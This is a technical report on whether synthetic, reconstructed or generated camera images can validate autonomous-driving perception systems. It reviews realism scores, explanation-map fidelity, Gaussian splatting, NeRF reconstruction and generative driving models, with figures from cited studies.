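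The more basic difficulty is that every pair needs a real recording, and usually real labels, which simulation was supposed to replace. Fokkinga and colleagues looked for a check that works without labels. Detectors tend to be less confident about distant vehicles, so they plotted confidence against each box's vertical position in the image, a rough stand-in for distance, and compared the curves for real and synthetic frames. Most of the curves differed, even in some scenes where the AP was similar. For the synthetic daytime junction, position explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in the large detector's confidence, so the curve was hardly a useful test. They concluded that nobody has yet found a way to validate a simulation without real datasets, and suggested using simulation to find conditions that might be difficult, then recording real data in them.

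A developer can limit the cost by pairing real and synthetic images for only a sample of scenes, then using statistical methods to correct the results from a much larger synthetic set. The sample has to include some randomly chosen scenes that the system passed in simulation, because any failures that the simulation missed are among them.

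## Whether realism scores predict how a perception system behaves

Pairing real and synthetic images is expensive, so developers often judge synthetic images by a realism score calculated from them. For testing, such a score is useful only if it predicts how the system under test will behave. For example, a frozen pedestrian detector should behave more as it does on the road when it runs on images from the simulator with the better score.

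### Scores that compare two images

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares an image with a reference image of the same scene, one small window at a time. For two matching windows x and y it multiplies three terms:

SSIM = [2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] · [2σₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)] · r,

where μ is the average brightness, σ the contrast (the standard deviation of the pixel values) and r the correlation between the pixel values of the two windows. The usual version also adds small constants that prevent division by zero. Suppose a window in the photograph has an average of 100 and a contrast of 20, the synthetic window has 120 and 10, and the correlation is 0.9. The terms are 0.98, 0.80 and 0.90, and SSIM is 0.71. Identical windows score 1.

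An image's SSIM score is the average over all windows, so it is a poor guide to small objects. A pedestrian 31 pixels tall and 9 wide covers 279 of the 469,000 pixels in an image of KITTI's size, and removing the person would lower the average by about 0.002. SSIM is also very sensitive to tiny misalignments. If a picket fence shifts sideways by the width of one bar, light pixels line up with dark ones and the correlation turns negative, although a detector would hardly be affected.

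Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is simpler and expresses the average squared difference between corresponding pixels in the two images on a logarithmic scale. LPIPS, a learned score, compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from each image, which brings it closer to human judgement. All three scores need a reference image.

### Scores that compare two sets of images

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) needs no pairs. A network called Inception, trained to classify everyday photographs, turns every image into a list of feature values. FID then describes the real set and the synthetic set by the mean and the spread of those values, assuming that they follow a bell curve. For a single feature the distance would be

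FID = (μ_real − μ_syn)² + (σ_real − σ_syn)².

If a feature averages 3 with a standard deviation of 2 in the photographs, and 5 with a standard deviation of 1 in the synthetic images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) is the sum of the squared differences, 4 + 1 = 5. The full version covers all the features and how they vary together. Kernel inception distance (KID) doesn't assume that the features follow a bell curve, and newer variants replace Inception with a larger model such as CLIP. The older Inception Score uses no real images. It is higher when the network classifies each image confidently and the set covers many classes.

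FID mixes the appearance gap with the content gap, because a street with more trees has different features even if the renderer is perfect. It can also miss important differences in content. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) criticises the single global comparison for overlooking how many objects each image contains, how large they are and which classes they belong to. A set that leaves out every distant pedestrian might therefore score almost as well as one that includes them.

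These scores are unreliable guides even to the value of images for training. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) notes that FID and the Inception Score often correlate weakly or inconsistently with the accuracy of the trained detector. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) gives an example from aerial and satellite images. Real training images had an FID of 2.1 against the test set. Adding generated images worsened the FID to 21.3, but the average accuracy of six networks rose slightly, from 76.5 to 77.6. Human ratings were no more reliable. People rated one generated set as more realistic than another (3.42 against 3.09 out of 5), but networks trained on the first set scored lower (58.3 against 66.2).

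### Scores built on the tested model

A third group of scores is computed by running the perception model itself. It includes the contextualised comparison that Elmquist and colleagues developed for their traffic cones, which compares a detector's accuracy on similar regions. *Synthetic Dataset Evaluation Based on Generalized Cross Validation* (2025) names two others, one that compares the attention maps of a lane-marking network and one that combines such maps with detection results.

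Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, distinguished four ways in which a synthetic image can match a real one. It can match in its pixels, in the network's internal features, in the network's output, or only in the safety consequences of that output. The last kind of match ignores harmless errors. If a car is moving slowly, it does not matter whether the network finds a pedestrian 200 m away, so a badly drawn figure at that distance does not count against the image.

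They also proved that a network's outputs for a synthetic image and the real one will practically match if the network gives practically the same output for every image within a distance ε of the synthetic one, and the real image lies within that distance. This condition is hard to meet. Neural networks can change their output after pixel changes too small for a person to notice, so ε may be tiny, and even a photorealistic image may differ from the real one by more than ε.

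Cheng and colleagues built four synthetic versions of KITTI scenes and tuned one generator to improve its safety match. The tuned images reproduced more of the detector's safety-critical errors, but the best settings for this were not necessarily the best for the other kinds of match. Under their definition, a synthetic image qualifies if at least one real image of the same scenario leads to the same safety outcome. A simulated pass would therefore qualify even if the network passed on one photograph and failed on all the others, which would give false confidence.

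### Thirteen scores and two driving tasks

Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, tested how well 13 common scores predict the behaviour of two driving networks. They produced synthetic images of varying quality with two image translators that work differently.

CycleGAN learns from unpaired sets of simulated and real images. One network translates simulated images into realistic ones, a second translates them back, and two others are trained to distinguish the results from genuine images. Training penalises any difference between the original image and the one that comes back, which discourages the translator from leaving out objects such as cars. Pix2pix needs matched pairs of images. In this study it learned to turn a map of labelled regions into the matching photograph, with a penalty for every pixel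 that differed. Lambertenghi and Stocco saved each translator after about 10, 50 and 90 per cent of its training, giving six versions for each task.

The first task was to detect vehicles in 1,064 image pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI, using YOLOv3 trained on COCO. The second was lane keeping with DAVE-2, a network that predicts a steering angle directly from a camera image. Its images came from a 1:16-scale model car on an 11 m indoor track and from a simulated copy, and the researchers matched 197 pairs by hand.

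For each image, they recorded the network's error, confidence and "attention error". To assess attention error, they used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence an output, and checked whether these regions covered the vehicles or the lane. They then measured how much each value differed from the one for the real image.

Translation helped lane keeping more than vehicle detection. All six translators brought steering errors closer to those on real images. Only the most thoroughly trained CycleGAN did the same for vehicle detection errors. No translator brought confidence closer to its level on real images in either task.

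The table gives the correlation of each of five scores with the departure in prediction error, as a range over the three versions of each translator. SSIM and PSNR are higher for better images, so they should correlate negatively with the error. The other three scores measure differences, so they should correlate positively.

| Score | Vehicles, CycleGAN | Vehicles, pix2pix | Lane, CycleGAN | Lane, pix2pix |
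|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | −0.03 to 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.28 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| PSNR | −0.09 to 0.08 | 0.30 to 0.35 | −0.45 to −0.33 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
| General segmentation score | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.10 to 0.23 | 0.18 to 0.25 | −0.10 to 0.11 |
| Tuned, all relevant classes | −0.09 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Tuned, one class | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

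SSIM was somewhat useful for predicting lane keeping on CycleGAN's images, but not for predicting vehicle detection on them. On pix2pix's images of vehicles, images with higher SSIM led to larger errors rather than smaller ones.

Scores that compare whole sets of images looked like better predictors. On the lane-keeping task, FID correlated at 0.64 with the steering error and at 0.86 with the difference in confidence, but the corresponding figures for vehicle detection were only 0.24 and 0.21. KID correlated at 0.54 with the error on both tasks. These figures seem to rest on six averages per task, one for each translator version. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so most of them are weak evidence. Lambertenghi and Stocco report even a correlation of 0.41 as significant, which six points could not support.

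### What tuning a score to the task changed

The scores in the last three rows of the table come from running segmentation networks on the translated images. Each score is the difference between the network's labels and the correct ones, which the simulator supplies, so it measures whether a car in the simulated scene is still recognisable as a car after translation. The general version used a ready-made network. For the tuned versions, Lambertenghi and Stocco trained a newer network, SegFormer, on the classes relevant to each task, then scored either all of these classes or only the most important one, "vehicle" or "road".

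The one-class score was the only one whose correlation with prediction error had the right sign for every translator on both tasks. Most of the improvement came from ignoring the other classes, since the tuned score for all classes did little better than the untuned ones. This makes sense, because errors in the sky lower a general score without hiding any cars.

The best correlation, 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation in the errors (0.57² = 0.32). Correlations with confidence were between 0.08 and 0.21. Correlations with attention on the vehicle task were negative, so images with better-preserved cars tended to show larger attention errors. The score also checks only whether the translator kept the content and does not compare the result with a photograph. A translated pedestrian who remains recognisable but stands out far too clearly would therefore score well, and that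 error leads to false confidence.

### Whether translated images still reveal faults

A translator can make a test easier by removing the difficult cases. Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images for Testing Autonomous Driving*, examined this risk with CycleGAN, their own translator SAEVAE, and a style-transfer method that copies the textures of one chosen picture. In SAEVAE, one network reconstructs the simulated image, and a second, trained on the target images and then frozen, penalises results unlike them. They tested four lane-keeping networks and one vehicle detector, YOLOv5.

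SAEVAE reduced the average steering error on simulated images from 0.522 to 0.364, compared with 0.245 on the images that served as real. Those "real" lane-keeping images came from the Udacity driving simulator, so this part of the study compares two simulators. SAEVAE also reduced how often the simulated cars left their lane on 100 random roads. For one network, the average was 2.47 times per road without translation and 1.47 with it. This is an improvement only if the missing failures were false alarms, and the study had no physical drives to check that.

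To estimate how many faults a test set could reveal, Amini and Nejati grouped the test images by the network's internal features and counted the groups, since error-causing images that lie close together probably share a cause. For one lane-keeping network the count rose from 2 before translation to 83 after SAEVAE, and for another from 2 to 104. For the vehicle detector it fell from 3 to 2. They concluded that translation preserves the ability to reveal faults. But the count appears to include all test images, not only those that caused errors, so the increases may mean only that translation spread the images out, perhaps by adding artefacts.

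We can learn almost nothing from the vehicle results, because the detector found next to no vehicles even in real KITTI images (AP 0.014). CycleGAN lowered the AP on Virtual KITTI images from 0.007 to 0.004. In the study by Lambertenghi and Stocco, a well-trained CycleGAN was the only translator that helped with vehicles on the same two datasets. Knowing which translation method was used is therefore little help in predicting its effect.

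### A score for style and a score from detectors

Yao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Style-Based Profiling Framework*, tried to measure appearance separately from content. Their method calculates a Gram matrix from the early layers of an image network, which respond to colours and textures. Each entry in the matrix is the product of two feature detectors' responses, summed over every position in the image. The matrix therefore shows which features occur together, such as fine grain and grey tones, but not where in the image they occur. A further network condenses the matrix to 64 numbers. The researchers trained the system to place all real datasets close together and each synthetic dataset apart from them. The score is the distance between the average for a synthetic dataset and the average for the real ones.

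The real datasets KITTI and Cityscapes scored 0.103 and 0.122, while the synthetic Virtual KITTI 2 and the original Virtual KITTI scored 0.275 and 0.316. The real datasets scored lower partly because the training labels already placed real before synthetic. Two datasets that were absent from training are more persuasive evidence. The real nuScenes scored 0.143, and SHIFT, which comes from the CARLA simulator, scored 0.210.

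The score also fell when a translator made CARLA images look more like real ones. The untranslated images scored 0.193, a version in the style of KITTI 0.172 and one in the style of Cityscapes 0.135. The two translations ranked in the opposite order under a second formula, which compares the whole distributions instead of their averages (0.158 for KITTI style and 0.170 for Cityscapes style).

Yao and colleagues did not run a perception model on any of these images, so their score may rank datasets by appearance without predicting how a model behaves. They found Virtual KITTI 2 more realistic than its predecessor, which is consistent with its better graphics. But for Cabon and colleagues' distance-estimating network, one of the newer copies was less like the real video than the older copy was.

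In *Quality Evaluation of Synthetic Images for Camera Object Detection Model*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) reconstructed drives from the Waymo dataset with Gaussian splatting and judged the images by how object detection models responded to them. Static scenes were already of high quality, but scenes with added moving objects needed better objects. They concluded that image-quality scores alone are a limited guide to improving a simulation, and that it matters more whether the simulation is reliable enough for the planned test.

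### Finding the pixels that decide an output

Equal outputs can have different causes. A steering network might turn left in a photograph because of the lane marking and in the synthetic copy because of an odd bright patch in the sky. The outputs agree, but the simulated result would not hold on a road where the marking had worn away. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, a paper from November, measured such differences with "decisive-feature fidelity", the distance between maps of the pixels that decide the output. They made a map as follows:

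1. Run the frozen network on the image and reduce its output to one number s, such as the steering value or the average probability of "drivable road".
2. Set a target 0.1 away from s.
3. Change the pixels step by step to make the following sum as small as possible: (s(x′) − target)² + w · (average change per pixel) + λ · (roughness of x′). Here x′ is the altered image, and w and λ set the price of large and ragged changes.
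4. Among the altered images that moved the output at least 80 per cent of the way, keep the one with the smallest change.
5. Record how much each pixel changed, averaged over the three colours.

The output depends most on the pixels that had to change a lot. To compare two maps, the researchers averaged each over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and took the mean squared difference between matching cells. Suppose the maps had only four cells, with the other two at zero in both maps after the road and the sky. If the real image's map had 0.03 on the road and 0.01 in the sky, and the synthetic image's map had 0.01 on the road and 0.03 in the sky, the distance would be (0.02² + 0.02²) / 4 = 0.0002. That is about the average distance for steering with the study's untuned generator.

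The grid is coarse, with each cell covering about 78 by 24 pixels of a KITTI image. The 31-pixel-tall pedestrian has an area only 15 per cent as large. None of the three frozen models was an object detector. One predicted a steering angle, and the other two marked drivable road and lane lines with a shared network called YOLOP.

### Output agreement and map distance

Safaei and colleagues used ten generators to produce a counterpart for each of 96 photographs from three KITTI drives. The generators were diffusion models, which build a picture from noise, here guided by a coloured label map of the scene. One was trained only to reproduce the target image. Of the other nine, three were also trained for output agreement with the photograph, three for a small map distance, and three for a small distance between maps summed by type of object.

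The study calculated SSIM against the target image, which was the Virtual KITTI 2 rendering of the scene. A high SSIM means that the generator imitated this rendering well, so the SSIM results can't show whether likeness to the photograph predicts anything. Output agreement and map distance do compare the generated image with the photograph.

If similar outputs came from similar evidence, high agreement would go with a small map distance and the correlation would be strongly negative. The researchers repeated the test on 60 pairs from two drives that the generators had not trained on:

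| Frozen model | Output agreement and map distance, 96 pairs | Output agreement and map distance, 60 held-out pairs | SSIM and map distance, 60 held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Drivable road | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.41 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

On the held-out drives, output agreement was nearly uncorrelated with map distance for all three models. Neither LPIPS, again measured against the rendering, nor the distance between the models' internal features predicted map distance well.

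The generated images were often poor counterparts of the real ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, average output agreement was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for drivable road and 0.12 for lane lines. The concern that a system may give the right output for the wrong reasons applies only to pairs whose outputs agree. In the study, 426 of 2,880 cases (14.8 per cent) had high apparent realism and a large map mismatch, but because "high" was defined by rank, one lane-line example qualified with an agreement of 0.20. If apparent realism and map mismatch were unrelated, 13.5 per cent of cases would be expected to fall into this group.

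The scores also conflicted. The three generators tuned for steering produced visibly broken scenes, with an SSIM of about 0.25 against 0.59 for the untuned generator. Yet one of them had the best output agreement of all ten on drivable road, 0.58 against 0.38, so a developer who selected generators by that score would have chosen one that produced broken scenes.

### Tuning a generator on the maps

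*Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, reported that tuning with map distance could improve a generator. It used 2,126 pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2 and adjusted only a few of the generator's settings, such as guidance strength and the contrast of the finished picture. On held-out pairs, map distance fell by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable road and 0.008 for lane lines, and output agreement rose for all three. For lane lines, tuning on output agreement alone reduced map distance slightly more.

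The November paper did not reproduce the gain. None of the tuned generators had a significantly smaller map distance than the untuned one, and the best differences were around a tenth of a standard deviation. With 96 pairs, the study could have missed a small benefit. Safaei and colleagues retrained the generator's own weights this time and used a different set of pairs, and they suggest these changes might explain the result. They also changed how they made the maps. The earlier method masked parts of the image and filled them in with plausible content, while the later one altered pixels directly, so the sizes of the distances in the two papers are not comparable.

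### How far explanation maps can be trusted

A correlation near zero could mean that output agreement reveals little about the evidence a network uses, or that the maps are too noisy to correlate with anything. The researchers tested the maps in several ways.

In the most convincing test, one copy of the steering network was trained to read its answer from a small patch in the top left of the image, and another to keep using the road. The patch was set so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network. On 60 images, the first copy's map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, and it was 2.1 times as far from the original network's map as the road-reading copy's map was. The method can therefore detect when a network gives the right output for the wrong reason, at least for steering and a strong artificial cue. The same setup did not work for drivable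 road and lane lines.

Other checks were less reassuring. When the researchers replaced the steering network's weights with random values, its map still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the original one, so part of the map reflects the image itself rather than what the network learned. They also made maps with a second method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The map distances from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.87 for drivable road, but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. For steering and lane lines, the choice of explanation method therefore largely determines which synthetic images appear to match. The drivable road model, where the methods agree, is also the only one for which SSIM was noticeably related to map distance.

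*C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), which sums the maps by type of object, has another weakness. For steering, the search for a small change typically ended 0.40 from its target value, five times the 0.08 the paper uses to judge convergence. Many of those maps therefore show changes that did not produce the intended output. The method in the November paper uses changes that move the output at least 80 per cent of the way to the target if it finds any, and otherwise uses the change that produced the largest shift.

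Summing the maps by type of object still makes them easier to act on. On the rendered copies of KITTI, buildings mattered less to both YOLOP tasks than in the photographs, while terrain, walls and sky mattered more to the steering network. An engineer could use this to decide whether to work on the sky or the buildings first. The sums are least reliable for people and traffic lights, which fill only a few cells of the grid.

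Safaei and colleagues recommend using the maps to screen scenes. A large distance between maps can be a reason for an engineer to review a scene, but a small one is not evidence of safety. The screen takes about one second per image and model, or 50 minutes for the whole benchmark. It is useful only if large distances predict later failures, which none of the three papers tested. A developer could test this by taking real and synthetic pairs whose outputs agree, dimming the light in both scenes, and checking whether the outputs then diverge more often where the maps had differed.

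## Images reconstructed from recordings or produced by generative models

Most of the synthetic images in the experiments so far were rendered from 3D models built by hand. Neural reconstruction instead uses one recorded drive, and generative driving models are trained on thousands of hours of video. The resulting images can look like photographs, so a developer judging them by eye will easily overlook their faults.

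### Fitting a scene to a recorded drive

Gaussian splatting builds a scene from soft, semi-transparent blobs, usually in these steps:

1. The algorithm places a blob at each of many known points in the street, which come from lidar or from details visible in several frames. Each blob has a position, a size in three directions, an orientation, a colour and an opacity.
2. It draws the scene as seen from one of the recorded camera positions. For each pixel it blends the blobs from front to back: C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …, where c is a blob's colour and α its opacity at that pixel.
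3. It compares the result with the recorded frame and changes the blobs slightly to reduce the difference.
4. It repeats this for all frames many thousands of times, splitting blobs where detail is missing and deleting those that have become almost invisible.

Suppose a pixel lies at the edge of a pedestrian's dark coat. The coat's blob has a brightness of 40 and an opacity of 0.6, the hedge blob behind it has a brightness of 120 and an opacity of 0.5, and the opaque wall at the back has a brightness of 200. The coat contributes 0.6 × 40 = 24 to the pixel, the hedge 0.4 × 0.5 × 120 = 24, and the wall 0.4 × 0.5 × 200 = 40, for a total of 88. Many other combinations of blobs would also give 88, so the recorded frame alone isn't enough to identify the correct one.

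Moving road users need their own blobs. *Real2Sim* (2026) models them separately from the background, so that an engineer can move a car without moving the street. Its renderings of two Waymo drives closely match the recordings, but it evaluates them on frames the algorithm was fitted to, which is the easiest test. An older technique, the neural radiance field (NeRF), stores the scene in a neural network that gives the colour and density at any point in space. According to *REAP*, simulator builders began with NeRFs and moved on to splatting, which draws images in real time.

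### Why quality falls away from the recorded path

A car drives mostly straight ahead, so its camera sees the street from a narrow range of angles, and blobs at the wrong distance can still match the recorded images. For example, the driver assistance camera from the start of this report has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If a post stands 20 m ahead and 1 m to the right, but the algorithm has placed its blobs 18 m ahead and 0.9 m to the right, both appear 50 pixels right of centre from the starting position. After the car has driven 5 m further, they are only about 2.5 pixels apart, so the recording does little to correct the error. From a viewpoint 2 m to the side of the starting position, they are 11 pixels apart, nearly half the width of a person at that distance.

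Lidar and additional cameras reduce such errors, but not on surfaces that no sensor recorded, such as the far side of a parked van.

Some researchers repair the new views with a generative model. *GeoV2V* (2026) uses the original video and an estimate of the scene's geometry to produce views shifted by 2 m. Without the dense part of that geometry, PSNR fell from 23.9 to 17.2. Without the original video, vehicles came out distorted, but PSNR fell only to 23.3 and SSIM from 0.697 to 0.695. A developer relying on these scores would hardly notice the distortion.

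*OneFixer* (2026) cleans up splatted images using lane and vehicle positions. When the researchers shifted these positions by a few decimetres, a typical size for perception errors, overall video quality did not fall systematically, but larger lane displacements made the lanes in the output less accurate. For a lane-keeping test, a sharp picture with a misplaced lane marking may be worse than a blurred one.

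### Detectors on real and reconstructed frames

Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, measured how reconstruction affects perception models. They used NeuRAD, a NeRF method for driving scenes, on nuScenes, a dataset of urban drives recorded with six cameras. They withheld some frames from the fitting, rendered the same views, and ran three 3D object detectors on both the recorded and rendered images.

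Lindström and colleagues also calculated a "detection agreement" from the nuScenes detection score, which combines AP with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. They calculated the score once with the detections in the real frames as the truth and once with those in the rendered frames, then averaged the two. A detector that produces the same detections in both versions, including the same mistakes, scores 100.

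| | FCOS3D | PETR | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, real frames | 32.2 | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| AP, rendered frames | 13.5 | 20.2 | 29.1 |
| Agreement | 46.3 | 55.4 | 76.6 |
| *After fine-tuning with rendered frames* | | | |
| AP, real frames | 31.2 | 35.1 | 38.5 |
| AP, rendered frames | 23.5 | 29.3 | 31.7 |
| Agreement | 58.7 | 70.7 | 78.9 |

On the same images, FCOS3D lost more than half of its AP and BEVFormer lost a quarter. A reconstruction that is adequate for one detector may therefore be useless for another, so a developer has to measure the gap for the detector that will run in the car.

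The test conditions were also favourable. The rendered views lay between frames that NeuRAD had been fitted to, and Lindström and colleagues left out night drives and heavy rain because no neural method could reproduce lens flare and water spray. NeuRAD treats every road user as a rigid body, so a walking pedestrian's legs don't move properly. Agreement also fell with distance. The study therefore provides the least evidence about distant pedestrians at night, who matter most for emergency braking.

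Lindström and colleagues proposed making the detector less sensitive to the renderer's faults (lower half of the table). They continued training each detector on its real images, replacing some with rendered versions. They also trained an image translator to add NeRF-like faults to ordinary photographs, which takes far fewer resources than reconstructing more drives. With the translated photographs, BEVFormer's agreement rose to 80.7, but PETR's AP on real frames fell from 38.6 to 31.4.

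Fine-tuning changes the system under test, so the simulated test applies to the detector in the car only if the developer installs the fine-tuned version. Any accuracy that the detector lost on real roads through fine-tuning then also affects the car.

### Moving the camera sideways

Lindström and colleagues tested views away from the recorded path by moving the virtual car sideways and adjusting the labels to match. They used the detectors that had been fine-tuned with translated photographs. The agreement between BEVFormer's detections in the reconstructed images and those in the real frames fell from 77.4 without a shift to 68.3 at 1 m and 59.5 at 2 m. FCOS3D's agreement fell from 61.6 to 42.6 and 39.7 at the same shifts. Both shifts are smaller than a lane change, which moves a car by more than 3 m.

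The renderer may not be responsible for all of this loss. No real photograph exists from the shifted position, and a real one might also have been harder for the network. A test of a mapping network that traces lane lines and road edges suggests this. When the virtual camera turned by 90 degrees, the network's AP fell to 5.2 on streets that were not in its training data. After training with rotated renderings it reached 17.3, and its AP on real photographs rose from 26.6 to 27.5. Part of the failure therefore came from the network's original training data, which included few views from such angles.

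Reconstruction should suit braking tests better than steering tests. A car that brakes in its lane stays on the recorded path and reaches each point later, so the background remains close to what the camera recorded. A pedestrian is harder to reproduce, because the car's later arrival changes the angle and distance from which the camera sees them.

### Steering a generative model

A generative driving model is usually a diffusion model, which has learned to remove added noise from real video and can therefore turn pure noise into new video. With no other input, it could produce any plausible drive, so developers give it further inputs, called conditions.

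Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *TeraSim-World* how they generate driving video with Cosmos-Drive, a family of models from NVIDIA. Their software fetches the street map of a chosen place, and a traffic simulator moves cars, cyclists and pedestrians across it. The software then draws the lane lines, the road edges and a box for each road user as the car's cameras would see them. A language model writes a description of the place from street-view photographs, leaving out the traffic. Cosmos-Drive generates the front camera's video from the drawn layout and the text, and a second model extends it to the other five cameras.

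An additional branch of the network feeds the layout into the generator. This branch contributes nothing at the start of training, so the generator starts with its existing ability to produce video and gradually learns to follow the layout. NVIDIA trained the models on about 20,000 hours of driving video, but only 750 hours had the maps and boxes needed to learn this.

Other models take a list of the car's future positions and headings as input and generate what the camera would see along that path. A driving function can then steer through the generated scene. Such models have to keep the scene stable over time. *GeoFlow* (2026) explains that textures flicker and shapes drift when a model starts each frame from independent noise, even though neighbouring frames show almost the same street.

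### Images that don't match their labels

Labels from a game engine are exact, but a generative model takes the label as input and produces images that usually, but not always, match it. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes invented content as a systematic problem of nearly all generative models, with objects appearing or disappearing without cause and geometry drifting.

If the generative model omits a pedestrian whose box was in the layout, a frozen detector that correctly reports an empty road is scored as having missed someone. Training on the same image teaches a network to detect pedestrians where there are none. If the model adds a pedestrian who was not in the layout, a correct detection counts as a false positive.

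In *GenLPO*, Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2026) search for such mismatches automatically. They run a frozen 3D detector on the real video, on a copy that has passed through the generator's compression, and on the generated video. An object counts as a mismatch only if the detector finds it in the first two but not in the third, which excludes objects that were already too hard to detect. They distinguish a missing object, with no detection near its box, from a position shift, where the detector finds the object too far from where it should be.

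Static surroundings have no bounding boxes to compare, so the check uses geometry. The estimated depth of each pixel and the camera's movement determine where that pixel should appear in neighbouring frames. If the generated video deviates from these predictions more than the real video does, a wall or kerb has changed shape.

Kuang and colleagues then trained two generators to avoid the faults they had found. This reduced the Fréchet video distance, a version of FID for video, by 17.5 and 18.8 per cent. That score doesn't measure label errors, but results on perception models also improved.

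The distance limits, taken from nuScenes, are loose for camera images. Even under the strictest limit, 0.5 m, a pedestrian 20 m away could appear 0.4 m to the side of the label and still pass. In the image, that person would be 25 pixels wide and displaced by 20 pixels, so the overlap with the labelled box would be only 5/45, or 0.11. A detector that found the person exactly would therefore fail the overlap limit of 0.5 usually used for detection in images.

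### Frozen models on generated video

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) applies perception models trained on real data to the output of six generators. The table shows four of these generators and the benchmark's ceiling for real video. The last column gives a classifier's average confidence in recognising pedestrians cropped from the images. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Video | 3D detection | Tracking | Map segmentation | Pedestrians recognised |
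|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real (ceiling) | 44.7 | 36.3 | 40.6 | 97.3 |
| DiST-4D | 33.2 | 15.3 | 35.6 | 51.0 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 30.9 | 13.3 | 33.6 | 55.7 |
| DreamForge | 26.7 | 10.3 | 30.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenDWM | 22.0 | 6.9 | 27.6 | 56.7 |

The best generator kept 87 per cent of the map score and 74 per cent of the detection score but only 42 per cent of the tracking score. Tracking gets worse when an object changes shape or colour between frames, and emergency braking relies on tracking to work out where a pedestrian is heading. DiST-4D did best with vehicles and roads but was among the weaker generators for pedestrians.

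Annotators rated OpenDWM the most realistic generator, at only 2.76 out of 10, but it came last in detection and tracking. Liang and colleagues attribute part of the success of DiST-4D and DriveDreamer-2 to the real frames they start from. These models' lead may shrink for scenes that nobody has filmed. A generator can score low on these tasks for leaving out an object as well as for drawing one unrealistically, because its images are scored against the labels it was supposed to follow.

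These generators date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But developers have to repeat the comparison for each new model, and it requires real video of the same scenes.

### Gains from training on generated video

Detectors have often seemed to improve when researchers trained them first on generated video images and then on real ones. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that such a detector trains for twice as long as the detector trained only on real images. Özeren and Bhowmick's mixtures have the same problem. Zeng, Wu and colleagues therefore gave the detector trained only on real images as many passes through its data as the other detector had.

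| Training images | AP, normal training | AP, double training |
|---|---|---|
| 28,130 real | 34.5 | 38.4 |
| With Panacea's generated video | – | 37.1 |
| With SubjectDrive's generated video | – | 38.1 |
| With 420 edited samples | 36.1 | 38.7 |

Panacea had appeared to improve on normal training by 2.6 points, but it did 1.3 points worse than a detector trained for equally long.

The 420 samples in the last row come from Dream4Drive, which Zeng and colleagues developed. It estimates the depth, surface directions and edges in a recorded video and places a 3D model of an object, such as a construction vehicle, at a chosen position. A generator then repaints the video around the object. Because the object's outline and position are fixed before the generator starts, the labels should be more reliable than with boxes alone. The gain was 1.6 points with normal training and 0.3 with double training.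 The smaller gain could be chance unless repeated training runs show the same. It also suggests that the detector could have learned much of what the edited samples taught it from the real images with more training.

### Repainting the real camera's view

Samak, Samak and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Real Diffusion*, trained steering networks only in a simulator, then used a diffusion model to repaint the real camera's frames to look like the simulator while the vehicle was driving. This worked better than repainting simulated frames to look real. They explain that the simulated style is a simpler target because many real textures correspond to one simulated texture. The model needed only five to ten simulator images to learn the style.

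They compared it with CycleGAN and domain randomisation on a small indoor car and a larger off-road vehicle, with ten runs each:

| Method | Successful runs, indoor | Successful runs, outdoor | Average steering offset, outdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 27 cm |
| CycleGAN | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 19 cm |
| Diffusion | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 cm |

With ten runs, the difference between nine successes and seven could easily be chance, so the smaller offset is the better evidence. The claim that the method closes the gap by over 40 per cent refers to a style score, which doesn't measure driving.

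The on-board computer ran 5.8 denoising steps a second. Even if each frame needed only one step, a car at 50 km/h would travel 2.4 m between frames. With too many steps, the model invented objects; at 30, it added a basketball, a hoop and players to the scene. If a braking system relied on these images live, an invented person could make the car brake unnecessarily, and the same kind of error could remove a real person from the image.

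### What developers say about their own models

Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis in the United States, announced a model built on Genie 3, a general video-world generator from Google DeepMind. The model produces camera and lidar data together, and engineers control it with text, road layouts and driving inputs. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded. Waymo calls this its most realistic option because the content comes from real footage. Waymo also says that purely reconstructed scenes break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, an effect Lindström and colleagues had measured. The announcement contains no figures on whether Waymo's perception system behaves the same on generated and real data.

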